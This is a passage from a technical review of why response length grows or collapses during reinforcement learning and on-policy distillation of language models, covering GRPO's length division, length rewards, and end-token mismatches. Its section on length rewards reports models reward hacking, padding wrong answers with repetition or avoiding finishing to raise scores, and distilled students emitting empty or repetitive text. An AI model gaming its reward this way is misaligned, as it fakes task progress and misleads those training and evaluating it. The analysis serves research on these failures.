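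Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones even without the bias, so their length alone is not evidence of it. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured responses to 500 maths questions from DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the pretrained model it was trained from, excluding truncated responses. Right answers averaged 621 characters and wrong ones 1,039 before reinforcement learning, compared with 4,965 and 8,206 afterwards. The researchers suggest that harder questions need longer responses and also produce more errors.

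The average lengths of right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold. Dividing by length would lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones, so it cannot by itself explain why both grew. The comparison is imperfect, because the trained model also solves harder questions, whose right answers may need more text. But something else probably made the right answers longer, whether useful reasoning or a general habit of writing more.

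In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) attribute more of the growth in length to GRPO's equal credit for every token. They show that, under common simplifying assumptions, GRPO amounts to repeated supervised training on the model's own responses, which reinforces right answers and suppresses wrong ones. In their experiments on arithmetic word problems and number puzzles, such training performed about as well as GRPO. They argue that equal credit combined with the length division encourages verbose responses, since no token's credit depends on how much it helped. But Dr. GRPO restrained the growth while still giving equal credit within a response, which suggests that the divisions matter more.

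### When the bias shortens responses

The same division can also make responses too short. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for a whole response:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}.$$

Its gradient still divides by the response length $|o_i|$, but clipping now removes whole responses from the update instead of single tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues set the clipping limits at 0.998 and 1.0025. A wrong response is removed when its ratio falls below the lower limit, and a right one when its ratio exceeds the upper limit. The lower limit is closer to 1, so clipping removes more wrong responses than right ones. The remaining update comes mostly from right responses, and among these, dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

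In otherwise identical runs with a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, GRPO lengthened the responses and GSPO made their length collapse. The collapse also depended on the training questions. When the researchers added a set of harder maths problems, responses grew under GSPO too.

Length-unbiased sequence policy optimisation (LUSPO) corrects GSPO's division by length by multiplying each response's term by its length. Responses were longer and accuracy was higher than with GSPO. For a 7-billion-parameter text model, the average validation response was 3,940 tokens with LUSPO and 2,611 with GSPO, and mean accuracy over four maths benchmarks was 41.3% with LUSPO and 37.3% with GSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the average lengths were 11,014 and 6,757 tokens respectively, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 83.6% and 76.7%.

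Correcting the same kind of bias restrained length in one project and increased it in another. Responses can still be long under a length-neutral loss, since longer reasoning may earn more reward. But LUSPO also gives long responses more total weight, so the gain in accuracy may not come only from removing the bias.

### Rewards for length

Whether the loss favours length depends on how the code weights right and wrong answers. An explicit reward for length can have a much stronger effect, because the model can get it by adding text without solving the problem.

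Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, started with a reward of 1 for a right answer and nothing for length. They used PPO to train two models that already imitated a long-winded reasoning model. Responses grew until many exceeded the context window of about 16,000 tokens, and training accuracy declined. The share of overlong responses levelled off below 100%, presumably because unfinished responses lost the reward. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, so the bias of PPO's usual credit rule cannot explain the growth. But the length division may have contributed, because the runs used OpenRLHF, one of the codebases in which Liu, Chen and colleagues found it.

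To control the growth, Yeo and colleagues designed a reward that depends on both correctness and length. For a response of length $L$ and a maximum of $L_{\max}$, it is

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right),$$

where $r_0$ is the reward at length zero and $r_L$ the reward as the length approaches the maximum. In the main setting, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as its length increased. The reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 towards 0, to encourage the model to keep searching when it was unlikely to be right. A response that reached the maximum got −10.

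The new reward stabilised both length and training accuracy, and benchmark results improved. With more training, however, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, which Yeo and colleagues call reward hacking. The word "alternatively", which they used as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common.

With a maximum of 14,336 tokens, a wrong answer of 3,584 tokens scores about −8.5. Padding it with repetition to 10,752 tokens raises the score to about −1.5, a gain of 7 points. Solving the problem in the original 3,584 tokens would gain about 10.4 points. When the model rarely solves a problem, repetition is far more certain to raise the score, and it earns most of the points that a correct answer would.

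Lower accuracy strengthened this pressure because more responses fell under the reward schedule that favoured length. If the model then repeats itself instead of attempting the problem, accuracy stays low and the pressure continues. Yeo and colleagues found that low training accuracy led to more repetition and made a stronger repetition penalty necessary. Their penalty subtracted 0.05 at each token of any 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. It shortened the responses and improved benchmark results, and it worked best when its effect stayed close to the repeated text.

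The balance between the rewards for right and wrong answers also affected length. If a short right answer gets a reward of 2 and a short wrong one gets a penalty of 10, stopping early has a positive expected reward only if the answer has more than about an 83% chance of being right. Raising the reward to 10 lowers that threshold to 50%. Yeo and colleagues found that responses became longer when rewards for right answers were lower relative to those for wrong ones, and they compare this to risk aversion. When they gave higher rewards to longer right answers, length grew very rapidly and the model became worse at finishing within the context window.

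*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a simpler reward:

$$R = \frac{L}{L_{\max}} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Although any right answer scores higher than any wrong one, a model can score higher on average by never finishing when its answer would probably be wrong. A response that fills the whole window scores 0 if the grader counts it as wrong, while a short attempt with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of about $2p-1$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%.

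In training, the length reward increased response length more than any of four alternatives, but fewer responses finished within the window and accuracy fell. Training only on questions whose right answers were longer than their wrong ones also lengthened responses and reduced accuracy. A reward for words such as "wait" and "verify", capped at 20 occurrences, was the only variant that did not clearly hurt performance. The researchers call this outcome reward hacking and conclude that developers should not reward length directly.

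*On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) reports that a length-based reward consistently led to longer responses and better reasoning. The reward was meant to offset a KL penalty, which is applied at every token for departing from the model's starting point and so discourages long responses. A length reward that cancels an existing penalty may thus be much less risky than one that leaves a net reward for every extra token, though the paper does not compare the two.

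### Whether longer responses reflect learned reasoning

Reasoning models' responses sometimes grow longer as their ability improves substantially. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, a 32-billion-parameter pretrained model began with responses of about 500 tokens. During reinforcement learning without a length reward, its responses grew and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%. It also used words associated with checking and correction more often.

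But accuracy can improve without longer responses. In the same paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from long solutions improved from 28.67% to 39.33% on AIME 2024, while its responses became slightly shorter. The researchers suggest that training removed redundant steps the model had copied. Fatemi and colleagues greatly shortened responses by training on eight problems, which also suggests that many of the tokens such models produce contribute little.

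An increase in response length can be a return to the model's original behaviour. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly from its pretrained version, response length first dropped and then rose again, but never exceeded its starting level. As length rose, the policy moved closer to the original model. They suspect that the KL penalty was pulling the responses back towards their earlier length. Accuracy rose steadily in these runs, but words such as "wait" and "alternatively" did not become much more frequent.

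Words that suggest self-reflection are weak evidence of useful reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues found them in the output of the pretrained model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, before any reinforcement learning. They also compared R1-Zero's responses to the same questions with and without self-reflection, and in nearly half of the cases the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate.

The main trends persist without the length bias. Under Dr. GRPO, length and reward still rose together early in training. Mu and colleagues, who trained models on only right answers or only wrong ones, likewise report that their findings hold despite GRPO's length bias. Their smaller model scored 28.80% on AIME 2024 before training, 34.95% after learning only from wrong answers, and 36.35% after learning from both kinds. So discouraging wrong answers, the part of the update that can lengthen responses,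 also improves accuracy.

Fatemi and colleagues combine the two views. They argue that negative rewards first push the model to write more, and that the extra text sometimes leads to a right answer, which training then reinforces. On this account, the growth in length starts as a side effect of the loss, but part of it becomes useful. This growth would be hard to distinguish from learned reasoning from accuracy and length alone.

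Models that begin with short responses often produce longer ones as training continues, while models first trained on long solutions often keep theirs at the same length or shorten them. Both may be approaching a useful length. But the models trained on long solutions also start out more accurate, and a loss that divides by response length, as GRPO's does, would shorten their responses for that reason too. The different starting points therefore don't show which explanation is right either.

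The comparison between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is the cleanest, since both use the same starting model and data. It suggests that much of the growth in response length while the reward is rising rapidly does not depend on GRPO's divisions, but that much of the growth after the reward levels off does. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this on small models and did not retrain DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so how much of that model's growth in length came from the loss remains unknown.

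## Per-token scores that misprice stopping

On-policy distillation (OPD) scores each token separately, so a longer response receives more scores. The sign of those scores and which tokens get credit for them determine whether this favours long or short responses.

### Rewards that add up step by step

Suppose an agent earns a reward $r$ at every step and nothing after the episode ends, so an episode of $T$ steps is worth $rT$. The agent gains by prolonging the episode if $r$ is positive and by ending it early if $r$ is negative. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best behaviour when all episodes have the same length, but it can when the agent chooses when to stop. If a 5-step solution earns 10 and a 50-step detour earns 8, a bonus of 0.1 per step raises the solution's total to 10.5 and the detour's to 13.

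*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to behave like an expert from recorded demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert, and the agent gets a higher reward for moves with a higher $D$. Two common rewards both rise with $D$ but differ in sign, since $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative and $\log D$ is never positive.

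Their example has three states. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never moves from 2 back to 1, so a fully trained discriminator gives that move $D = 0$, and the positive form of the reward is zero. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each agent's moves, which gives $D = 1/2$ and a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the second agent's, which gives $D = 2/3$ and a reward of $\log 3$, about 1.10. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. The detour scores higher because the backward move, though it earns nothing, lets the agent collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice.

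With the positive reward, an agent can do fairly well without any information about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed $D$ at 0.5 for every move, which gives a reward of $\log 2$ per step, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to avoid falling. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat one trained to copy the expert's moves directly. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish as quickly as possible, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

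Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. A third form, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can take either sign. With a perfect discriminator, it equals the log of the ratio between how often the expert makes a move and how often the agent does, so it is close to the score in OPD. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so the rewards are mostly negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties.

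In all these cases, the state after the end of an episode has an implicit reward of zero, which is the worst possible value if rewards are positive and the best if they are negative. The paper addresses this by having the discriminator score this final state too, so the agent learns a reward for having stopped.

### Summed scores in distillation

In OPD, the expected score at each position is the negative of the reverse KL between student and teacher, so it is never positive, and it is zero only if both models give the same probabilities. Single tokens can score above zero, but on average each further token lowers the response's total score, and ending the response avoids further reductions.

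If the update credits each token with its own score and all later ones, the student can therefore gain by stopping early. Suppose a student writes 200-token answers with an average mismatch of 0.05 nats (natural-log units) per token, for a total of 10 nats. If the teacher gives an immediate end token a probability of 1 in 10,000, a student that always ends at once has a total mismatch of $-\log(0.0001)$, or about 9.2 nats, so the empty answer is closer to the teacher by this measure. An exact copy of the teacher would have a total mismatch of zero, but a small student may be unable to match the teacher exactly.

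Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, ran into this problem in an early study of on-policy distillation. They found that the summed score favours short text and leads the student to output empty responses. Their correction divides the sum of the later scores by roughly the number of tokens it covers:

$$R^{\text{norm}}_{t+1} = \frac{1}{T-t-1}\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} A_k.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the response and $A_k$ is the score of token $k$. The score at the current position is computed separately, as an exact average over the whole vocabulary.

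To measure the effect, Gu and colleagues distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million. They scored the student on validation questions by Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with reference answers. It scored 27.4 with the full method and 17.4 without length normalisation. Reverse KL, the training objective, also fell in the runs without their safeguards, even though those students quickly learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability.

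### Crediting each token with its own score

Most current implementations multiply each token's gradient by that token's score alone instead of the sum. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) lists length bias and high variance as drawbacks of the sum. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* cites simplified worst-case bounds on the variance, which grow with $T^4$ for full-sequence credit and with $T^2$ for own-score credit. A response ten times as long raises the first bound 10,000-fold and the second 100-fold. Later scores may also be less reliable, because the text the teacher scores depends increasingly on the student's earlier choices.

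But an early token influences everything after it, and own-score credit ignores that influence. The survey places both rules on one scale, where token $t$ gets the credit

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} A_k.$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the full sum, and $\gamma = 0$ gives own-score credit. A value below 1 generally changes both the average direction of the update and its noise. Subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prefix leaves the average direction unchanged.

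Crediting each token with only its own score also removes the incentive to stop early that summing the scores creates. The student is still penalized for each further token it writes, but those penalties don't count against its earlier decision to keep writing.

### The missing push towards stopping

Yang and colleagues work out what this omission does to the end token. Let $V(s)$ be the expected total mismatch from prefix $s$ onwards, meaning the reverse KL between student and teacher over all the remaining tokens. After an end token there is nothing left to compare, so $V$ is zero. The gradient of the full reverse KL multiplies token $t$'s contribution by

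$$A_t^{*} = A_t - V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix after adding that token. Standard OPD uses $A_t$ alone. It leaves out a penalty on every token that continues the response and leaves out nothing on the end token.

The omitted penalty matters for stopping because all the tokens share a total probability of one. By the rule for logits given earlier, sampling a token with advantage $A$ changes the end token's logit by $A(1-p)$ if the sampled token is the end token and by $-Ap$ if it is any other, where $p$ is the student's probability of stopping. Write $V(s,y)$ for the expected mismatch after adding token $y$ to prefix $s$, and $e$ for the end token. Averaging the effect of the omitted term over the student's choices gives

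$$\Delta_e^{*} - \Delta_e^{\text{OPD}} = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,V(s,y)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y=e] - p\big) = p\,C,$$

$$C = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\,V(s,y).$$

The first term in the bracket disappears because $V(s,e) = 0$. Neither $p$ nor $C$ can be negative, so the full gradient always pushes the stopping logit up at least as much as OPD does (Proposition 1 in Yang et al.). With $p = 0.05$ and $C = 12$ nats, the difference is 0.6 before multiplying by the learning rate.

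This bias is relative, and OPD can still teach the student to stop more often. OPD pushes the stopping logit by $p(A_e + K)$, where $A_e$ is the end token's score and $K$ is the reverse KL at that position. If the student gives stopping a 5% probability, the teacher gives it 20%, and the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens, OPD pushes the stopping logit up by about 0.07, while the full gradient pushes it up by 0.67.

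If the teacher assigns stopping a probability of only 1%, OPD pushes the stop logit down by about 0.08, which is what a developer would want. The full gradient still pushes it up by 0.52, because ending now avoids 12 nats of future mismatch. The same bias towards early endings produced empty responses in Gu and colleagues' work. Proposition 1 therefore compares OPD with a standard that can favour stopping too soon, and restoring the missing push in full could replace overlong responses with ones that end too early.

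The bias fades as the student learns. $C$ cannot exceed $V(s)$, the total remaining mismatch, which approaches zero as the two models' predictions converge. If $C$ falls from 12 nats to 1, the missing push falls from 0.6 to 0.05. A discount would restore part of the push from the start. With the 12 nats spread evenly over the next 240 tokens, $\gamma = 0.99$ would count about 4.5 nats and leave a gap of about 0.37. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* also proposes, but only as a hypothesis, training a value model to predict the later scores, which would estimate the missing term with less noise than the raw sum.

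Scoring the whole vocabulary at each position does not correct the omission, which comes from treating the student's text as fixed during the update. A full-vocabulary loss on fixed prefixes still does this. The proof also assumes idealised conditions, in which both models use the same end token, the rollouts are fresh, and the update sums the token losses without clipping them or weighting them by length.

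Some of Yang and colleagues' training runs fit the prediction. After they corrected for mismatched end tokens, responses in their Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 runs lengthened and then shortened, as they would if the bias shrank during training. The growth was weak for Qwen3 and stronger for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, whose stopping probabilities also stayed low for longer.

But other causes could also produce the early growth. Near the end of many early rollouts, the teacher assigned an even lower probability to stopping than the student did, so the end token's own score was already negative there. Yang and colleagues call the omitted term a plausible contributor. This could be tested directly by restoring the term and checking whether the early growth disappears. The late collapse of K2-Horizon, in which almost all rollouts eventually filled the budget, is harder to explain this way, since the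 effect of omitting the term should be small by then unless the two models have diverged again.

### Padding and early stopping

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* offers another explanation of length problems, based on the average score of a response,

$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t.$$

A student can raise this average without improving its answer, either by padding a bad response or by cutting a response short after a good start. For padding, suppose the actual reasoning ends after $n$ tokens with a total score of $S$, and filler with an average score of $f$ extends the response to $T$ tokens. Then

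$$\bar{a} = \frac{S + (T-n)f}{T}.$$

If 200 tokens of faulty reasoning total −60, the average is −0.30. After another 1,800 tokens of neutral filler, it is −0.03.

Neutral filler is a realistic assumption. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the scores of sampled tokens cluster near zero, with a heavy tail of strongly negative values. So a total of −60 might come from ten tokens at −6 each, surrounded by text on which the two models nearly agree.

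Early stopping pays if the first $m$ tokens of a response have a better average than the whole:

$$\frac{A_1 + \dots + A_m}{m} > \bar{a}.$$

A stock opening, such as a restatement of the problem, may score well because the teacher would write it too, while the reasoning that follows risks low scores. If 15 opening tokens total +1.5, they average +0.10, compared with −0.30 for the full response above.

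However, the end token's score also counts toward the average. If the student gives the end token a 30% probability after the opening and the teacher gives it 1 in 10,000, it scores about −8. The 16 tokens then average −0.41, which is worse than the full response's average. Stopping early therefore does not raise the average if the teacher gives the early end token a very low probability.

The paper shows both patterns in training runs with a limit of 16,384 tokens. In one run, a post-trained Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher given extra reinforcement learning. The student's responses grew until truncation removed the final answers, and accuracy collapsed. In the other, a base version of the student learned from a reinforcement-trained teacher of the same size and eventually produced only extremely short responses. In both runs, the average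 advantage rose while accuracy fell.

These runs show that the teacher's scores can improve while the answers get worse. The runs are weaker evidence that the students changed length because it raised the average score. The expected score at each position is the negative KL divergence between the two models, so the average rises towards zero whenever they agree more closely on the student's text. A response that fills most of the budget with predictable text will therefore have an average near zero, regardless of why it is long.

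Averaging also complicates a measure that the same paper uses to judge teachers. The paper calculates the average score per token of each response, then subtracts the mean for wrong responses from the mean for right ones. It takes a negative result, such as the one for the 4-billion-parameter teacher with a base student, to mean that the teacher's signal is misleading. But a negative result may partly reflect length. If a right answer totals −20 over 200 tokens and a padded wrong answer totals −60 over 2,000, their averages are −0.10 and −0.03, so the measure is negative even though the teacher penalised the wrong answer three times as much in total.

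### Whether dilution rewards the filler

The padding argument assumes that the update increases the average score by making the response longer, which depends on the credit rule. Suppose the student has written the faulty reasoning, with a total score of −60, and its 200th token will be either an end token that scores 0 or the first of 1,800 filler tokens that score −0.01 each. The filler would bring the response to about 2,000 tokens.

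| Credit for each token | If the student stops | If it starts the filler | What the update favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score plus all later scores | 0 | −18 | Stopping |
| Own score plus the average of later scores | 0 | −0.02 | Stopping, very slightly |
| Own score only | 0 | −0.01 | Stopping, very slightly |
| Average over the whole response | −0.30 | −0.039 | Filler |

Dilution rewards the filler only in the last row, where the end token shares the penalty for the earlier mistakes. The end token of a wrong answer also shares the penalty in GRPO, with the effect on length described earlier.

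But the loss in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* multiplies each token's gradient by a score based on that token alone, as standard OPD does, rather than by the average over the whole response. The filler tokens therefore get a gradient close to zero, however bad the reasoning before them was. The measured average $\bar{a}$ improves, but no gradient passes through $T$ to reward the student for it.

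Dilution does weaken the penalty on the mistakes themselves if the update averages within each response. *Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) describes a version of OPD that does this. The student then takes longer to unlearn the mistakes, and if it tends to ramble after them, the rambling may last longer too, though dilution doesn't explain how the rambling begins.

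Even that effect nearly disappears if the update averages over all tokens in the batch, as Yang and colleagues' update does. In a batch of 128 responses of 200 tokens each, adding 1,800 filler tokens to one response lowers the weight of every token by only about 7%, including those in the good responses. If many responses contain filler, the weights fall further, but padding still gives a response no advantage over the others.

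Averaging within a response doesn't make own-score credit reward early stopping either. If the end token after a short opening scores −8, the update lowers that token's probability, however well the opening scored. Averaging gives every token in a short response more weight, including the end token, so it also strengthens the penalty for stopping.

Under own-score credit, the direct push on stopping at a given position is therefore $p(A_e + K)$, and earlier mistakes affect it only by changing the two models' predictions there. The push turns negative when the teacher's probability for the end token is so low that $A_e < -K$. This could happen because the teacher gives more probability to continuing the text, even if it is repetitive, or to a different end token. Clipping extreme scores shortened responses in one of the experiments in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, but clipping would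 also reduce a large penalty on the end token, so this result does not show that dilution caused the growth.

*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* uses another version of OPD, which compares the student and teacher on the teacher's most likely tokens and always adds the stop tokens to that set. This gives a student that rarely samples its end token a signal from the teacher about stopping at every position, even where the student would never have tried to stop.

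## When student and teacher use different end tokens

When the student and teacher mark the end of a response with different tokens, the teacher can give the student's end token a very low probability even where it would have ended the response itself. Yang and colleagues identify this mismatch as a major cause of length inflation in on-policy distillation. In several pairs of models, changing only how the loss treats end tokens removed most of the growth in length.

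### Why related models end differently

In pretraining, a model reads documents that end with a document-end token. It then learns to hold conversations in post-training, where each turn ends with a turn-end token. Both tokens are in the vocabulary during both stages.

A model's configuration also lists the tokens at which the software should stop generating. The base (pretrained) version of Qwen3 lists only the document-end token, while the post-trained version lists both end tokens. Base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 differ similarly. But which end token a model tends to produce depends on its learned probabilities, not on this list.

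### How the loss penalises a correct stop

Suppose a base student has just finished its answer and a post-trained teacher scores its next token. The probabilities below are invented, except for $10^{-11}$, which is roughly what Yang and colleagues measured for the turn-end token in the Qwen3 student. The table treats all further text as a single token.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage | Average change in logit |
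|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-end | 80% | 0.0001% | −13.6 | −1.95 |
| More text | 20% | 5% | −1.4 | +1.95 |
| Turn-end | $10^{-11}$ | 95% | +25.3 | +0.0000000004 |

The last column uses a formula that Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, derive for the average update to the logit of token $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_b] = \eta\,\pi_\theta(b \mid s)\,\big(A_b - \bar{A}\big).$$

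$\bar{A}$ is the student's average advantage at that position, about −11.2 in the example, and the table leaves out the learning rate $\eta$. Both models are most likely to stop here, but the update makes the student more likely to continue, because the advantage of more text, though negative, is well above the average. The turn-end token has by far the highest advantage, but its update is tiny because the formula multiplies by the student's probability for that token, which is almost zero.

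In practice, the student would probably never sample the turn-end token. Yang and colleagues' main run generated at most 92 million tokens. Even if the turn-end token had a probability of $10^{-11}$ at every position, the chance of sampling it during the run would be less than 1 in 1,000.

The student is still following its objective here. If it cannot produce the turn-end token, it minimises reverse KL by matching the teacher's relative probabilities for the other tokens. In the example, the teacher makes more text 50,000 times as likely as the document-end token. The student's optimal probability of stopping is therefore about 1 in 50,000, at a position where the teacher would stop 95% of the time.

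The same scores would discourage stopping even on a fixed set of the student's rollouts, so this effect does not depend on the length feedback loop. Fresh rollouts strengthen this effect once the student starts to write past its answers.

Scoring more of the vocabulary does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a limit of 4,096 tokens, approximating reverse KL over 16 top tokens at each position. Over 200 steps, the share of maths rollouts that hit the limit rose from 14% to 100%, and the share of programming rollouts that finished fell from 95% to 5%.

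### The Qwen3 experiment and four corrections

Yang and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, as the teacher. Each of the 200 training steps used 64 rollouts, four for each of 16 maths problems, each limited to 7,168 tokens. Responses grew longer until many reached that limit. In one test response, the student reached the right answer after 462 tokens and then wrote 7,730 redundant ones before the software cut it off.

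Truncation itself may explain part of the fall described earlier in the student's stopping probability, from about 0.8 to near zero. The last position of a finished rollout is where the student stopped, but a truncated rollout can break off mid-sentence, where even a well-functioning model would continue. So the fall alone can't show whether the student stopped less because the loss penalised stopping. The comparison of four corrections is better evidence.

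| Correction | What it changes | Effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stop list | The software halts on either end token | Almost none |
| Teacher mapping | The loss moves the teacher's probability for every end token to the student's usual one | Close to the teacher's length |
| Single stop action | The loss adds up the end-token probabilities in both models and compares the totals | Close to the teacher's length |
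| Single end token | The same mapping, and the student cannot sample any other end token | Close to the teacher's length |

The shared stop list fails because it leaves the loss unchanged. Generation would now also stop at a turn-end token, but the student almost never produces one. When the student produces a document-end token, generation stops as before, and the teacher's score still penalises that token.

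Teacher mapping corrects the score. In the example above, the teacher's 95% probability for the turn-end token moves to the document-end token. The document-end token's advantage changes from −13.6 to +0.17, and the average update raises its logit by 0.25 instead of lowering it by 1.95.

A single stop action gives the same advantage without choosing a preferred token. For a set $E$ of equivalent end tokens, the loss uses

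$$\bar{\pi}(\text{stop} \mid s) = \sum_{e \in E} \pi(e \mid s).$$

The gradient of the student's total is then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \bar{\pi}_\theta(\text{stop} \mid s) = \sum_{e \in E} \frac{\pi_\theta(e \mid s)}{\bar{\pi}_\theta(\text{stop} \mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e \mid s),$$

so each end token gets a share of the update in proportion to how much the student already uses it. A student that nearly always stops with the document-end token can keep doing so, and the loss only asks it to stop about as often as the teacher would.

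Yang and colleagues recommend teacher mapping as the simplest choice for Qwen3 and the single stop action as the default for other families. They say *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had already mapped Qwen3's two end tokens to one stopping event, though it did not focus on the mismatch.

### Removing the penalty without teaching the student to stop

Zhang and colleagues independently tested the explanation with the same student and the larger Qwen3-8B teacher. At the end of ordinary training, 95% of rollouts hit the 4,096-token limit. When they mapped the student's end token to the teacher's, only 25% did. Validation responses averaged 3,939 tokens with the mapping and 7,234 without it.

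They also ran a version that kept the mismatch but ignored the gradient wherever the student had sampled an end token. It gave almost the same result, with 25% of rollouts at the limit and an average validation length of 3,761 tokens. In this version, the student got no direct credit for stopping and didn't learn the teacher's end token from those positions. So in this pair the damage came mainly from the false penalty, and much less from the student's failure to learn the turn-end token.

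The 25% rate is still higher than the 14% the same student started with in the 16-token experiment. The student may have learned from its teacher to write longer solutions, or something else may have lengthened its responses.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a persistent penalty on any token causes a collapse. Starting from the corrected setup, they fixed the teacher's log-probability at −10 for each of five ordinary tokens separately, including "The", "So" and a paragraph break. In each run, the student stopped using the penalised token. The penalised paragraph break fell from 1.8% of the student's tokens to 0.02%. Accuracy dropped slightly, but the student found other wording that the teacher accepted. An end token has no such substitute, so a student that cannot use it has to keep writing.

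### Llama and Gemma

The mismatch also appears in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In both, ordinary OPD drove the student's total probability of stopping to near zero at the end of rollouts. Using the single stop action made rollouts substantially shorter and much less often truncated.

Gemma 3 is the clearest example of an end-token mismatch that comparing configuration files would miss. Its base and post-trained versions list the same two end tokens, so the software already stops on either, as it does with the shared stop list in the Qwen3 experiment. But the base student puts most of its stopping probability on the document-end token, while the post-trained teacher gives the turn-end token a higher probability. After the correction, the student stopped reliably and still used its own token.

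The correction worked less well in Llama 3.2, where responses stayed further above the teacher's length than in the other two families. Better stopping also did not consistently improve maths scores. Llama 3.2's scores stayed near zero with and without the correction. In Qwen3, OPD could raise accuracy even when responses became much too long, depending partly on the answer format and grader.

All these experiments used single-turn maths, where every end token ends the response. In a system that uses tools, one token may end a message and hand control to a tool while another ends the assistant's turn. Merging those two could make the model call a tool when it should have ended its turn. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against applying their correction to such systems without distinguishing between the tokens' functions.

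### K2-Horizon and the late return of length inflation

According to MBZUAI-IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*, K2-Horizon's developer released intermediate checkpoints so that others could study how capabilities change during training. Researchers can also use these checkpoints to follow the model's end-token preferences as it develops. The configured end tokens stay the same throughout, so only the learned preferences differ. Yang and colleagues used the final model as the teacher for students from three earlier stages.

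As in Qwen3, the pretrained student preferred the document-end token and the teacher preferred the turn-end token. But this student already gave the turn-end token enough probability for it to be sampled, and ordinary OPD moved the student's stopping probability to that token. If the student in the earlier example gave the turn-end token a probability of 1% instead of $10^{-11}$, the average update would raise the token's logit by about 0.16, and by more as the token became more common. A mismatch is therefore much more dangerous when the student almost never uses the teacher's end token.

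Students from the two later stages, midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, already used the turn-end token often. They kept stopping normally under ordinary OPD, and the single stop action made little difference to their response length or accuracy.

The pretrained student's responses grew longer and then levelled off. The late collapse described earlier came only after the student had adopted the teacher's end token. The collapse also happened when the loss treated both end tokens as one stop action, so the difference in end tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the collapse may be related to OPD's neglect of future mismatch, but they leave the cause unexplained in their conclusions.

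The length of the runs also limits what the successful corrections show. The run that collapsed late lasted 400 steps, while the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma runs and those from K2-Horizon's later stages lasted 200. Some of these shorter runs might also have collapsed with more training. Extending the corrected Qwen3 run to 400 steps would be a simple way to check this.

### Does the failure to stop come first?

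Other researchers explain length inflation differently. Luo and colleagues argue that the teacher's scores favour repetitive text. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, attribute late collapse under large generation budgets to teacher guidance that gets worse further into a response. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) links the growth in length to entropy collapse, in which a model's predictions become nearly certain. Yang and colleagues reply that all these mechanisms begin only after the student has failed to stop, and that an end-token mismatch can cause that initial failure.

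This is partly true by definition, since a response can only become too long if the model has not ended it, but that doesn't explain why the model didn't stop. A student that is repeating itself may give the end token a low probability because the next repetition is so predictable, in which case the repetition causes the failure to stop.

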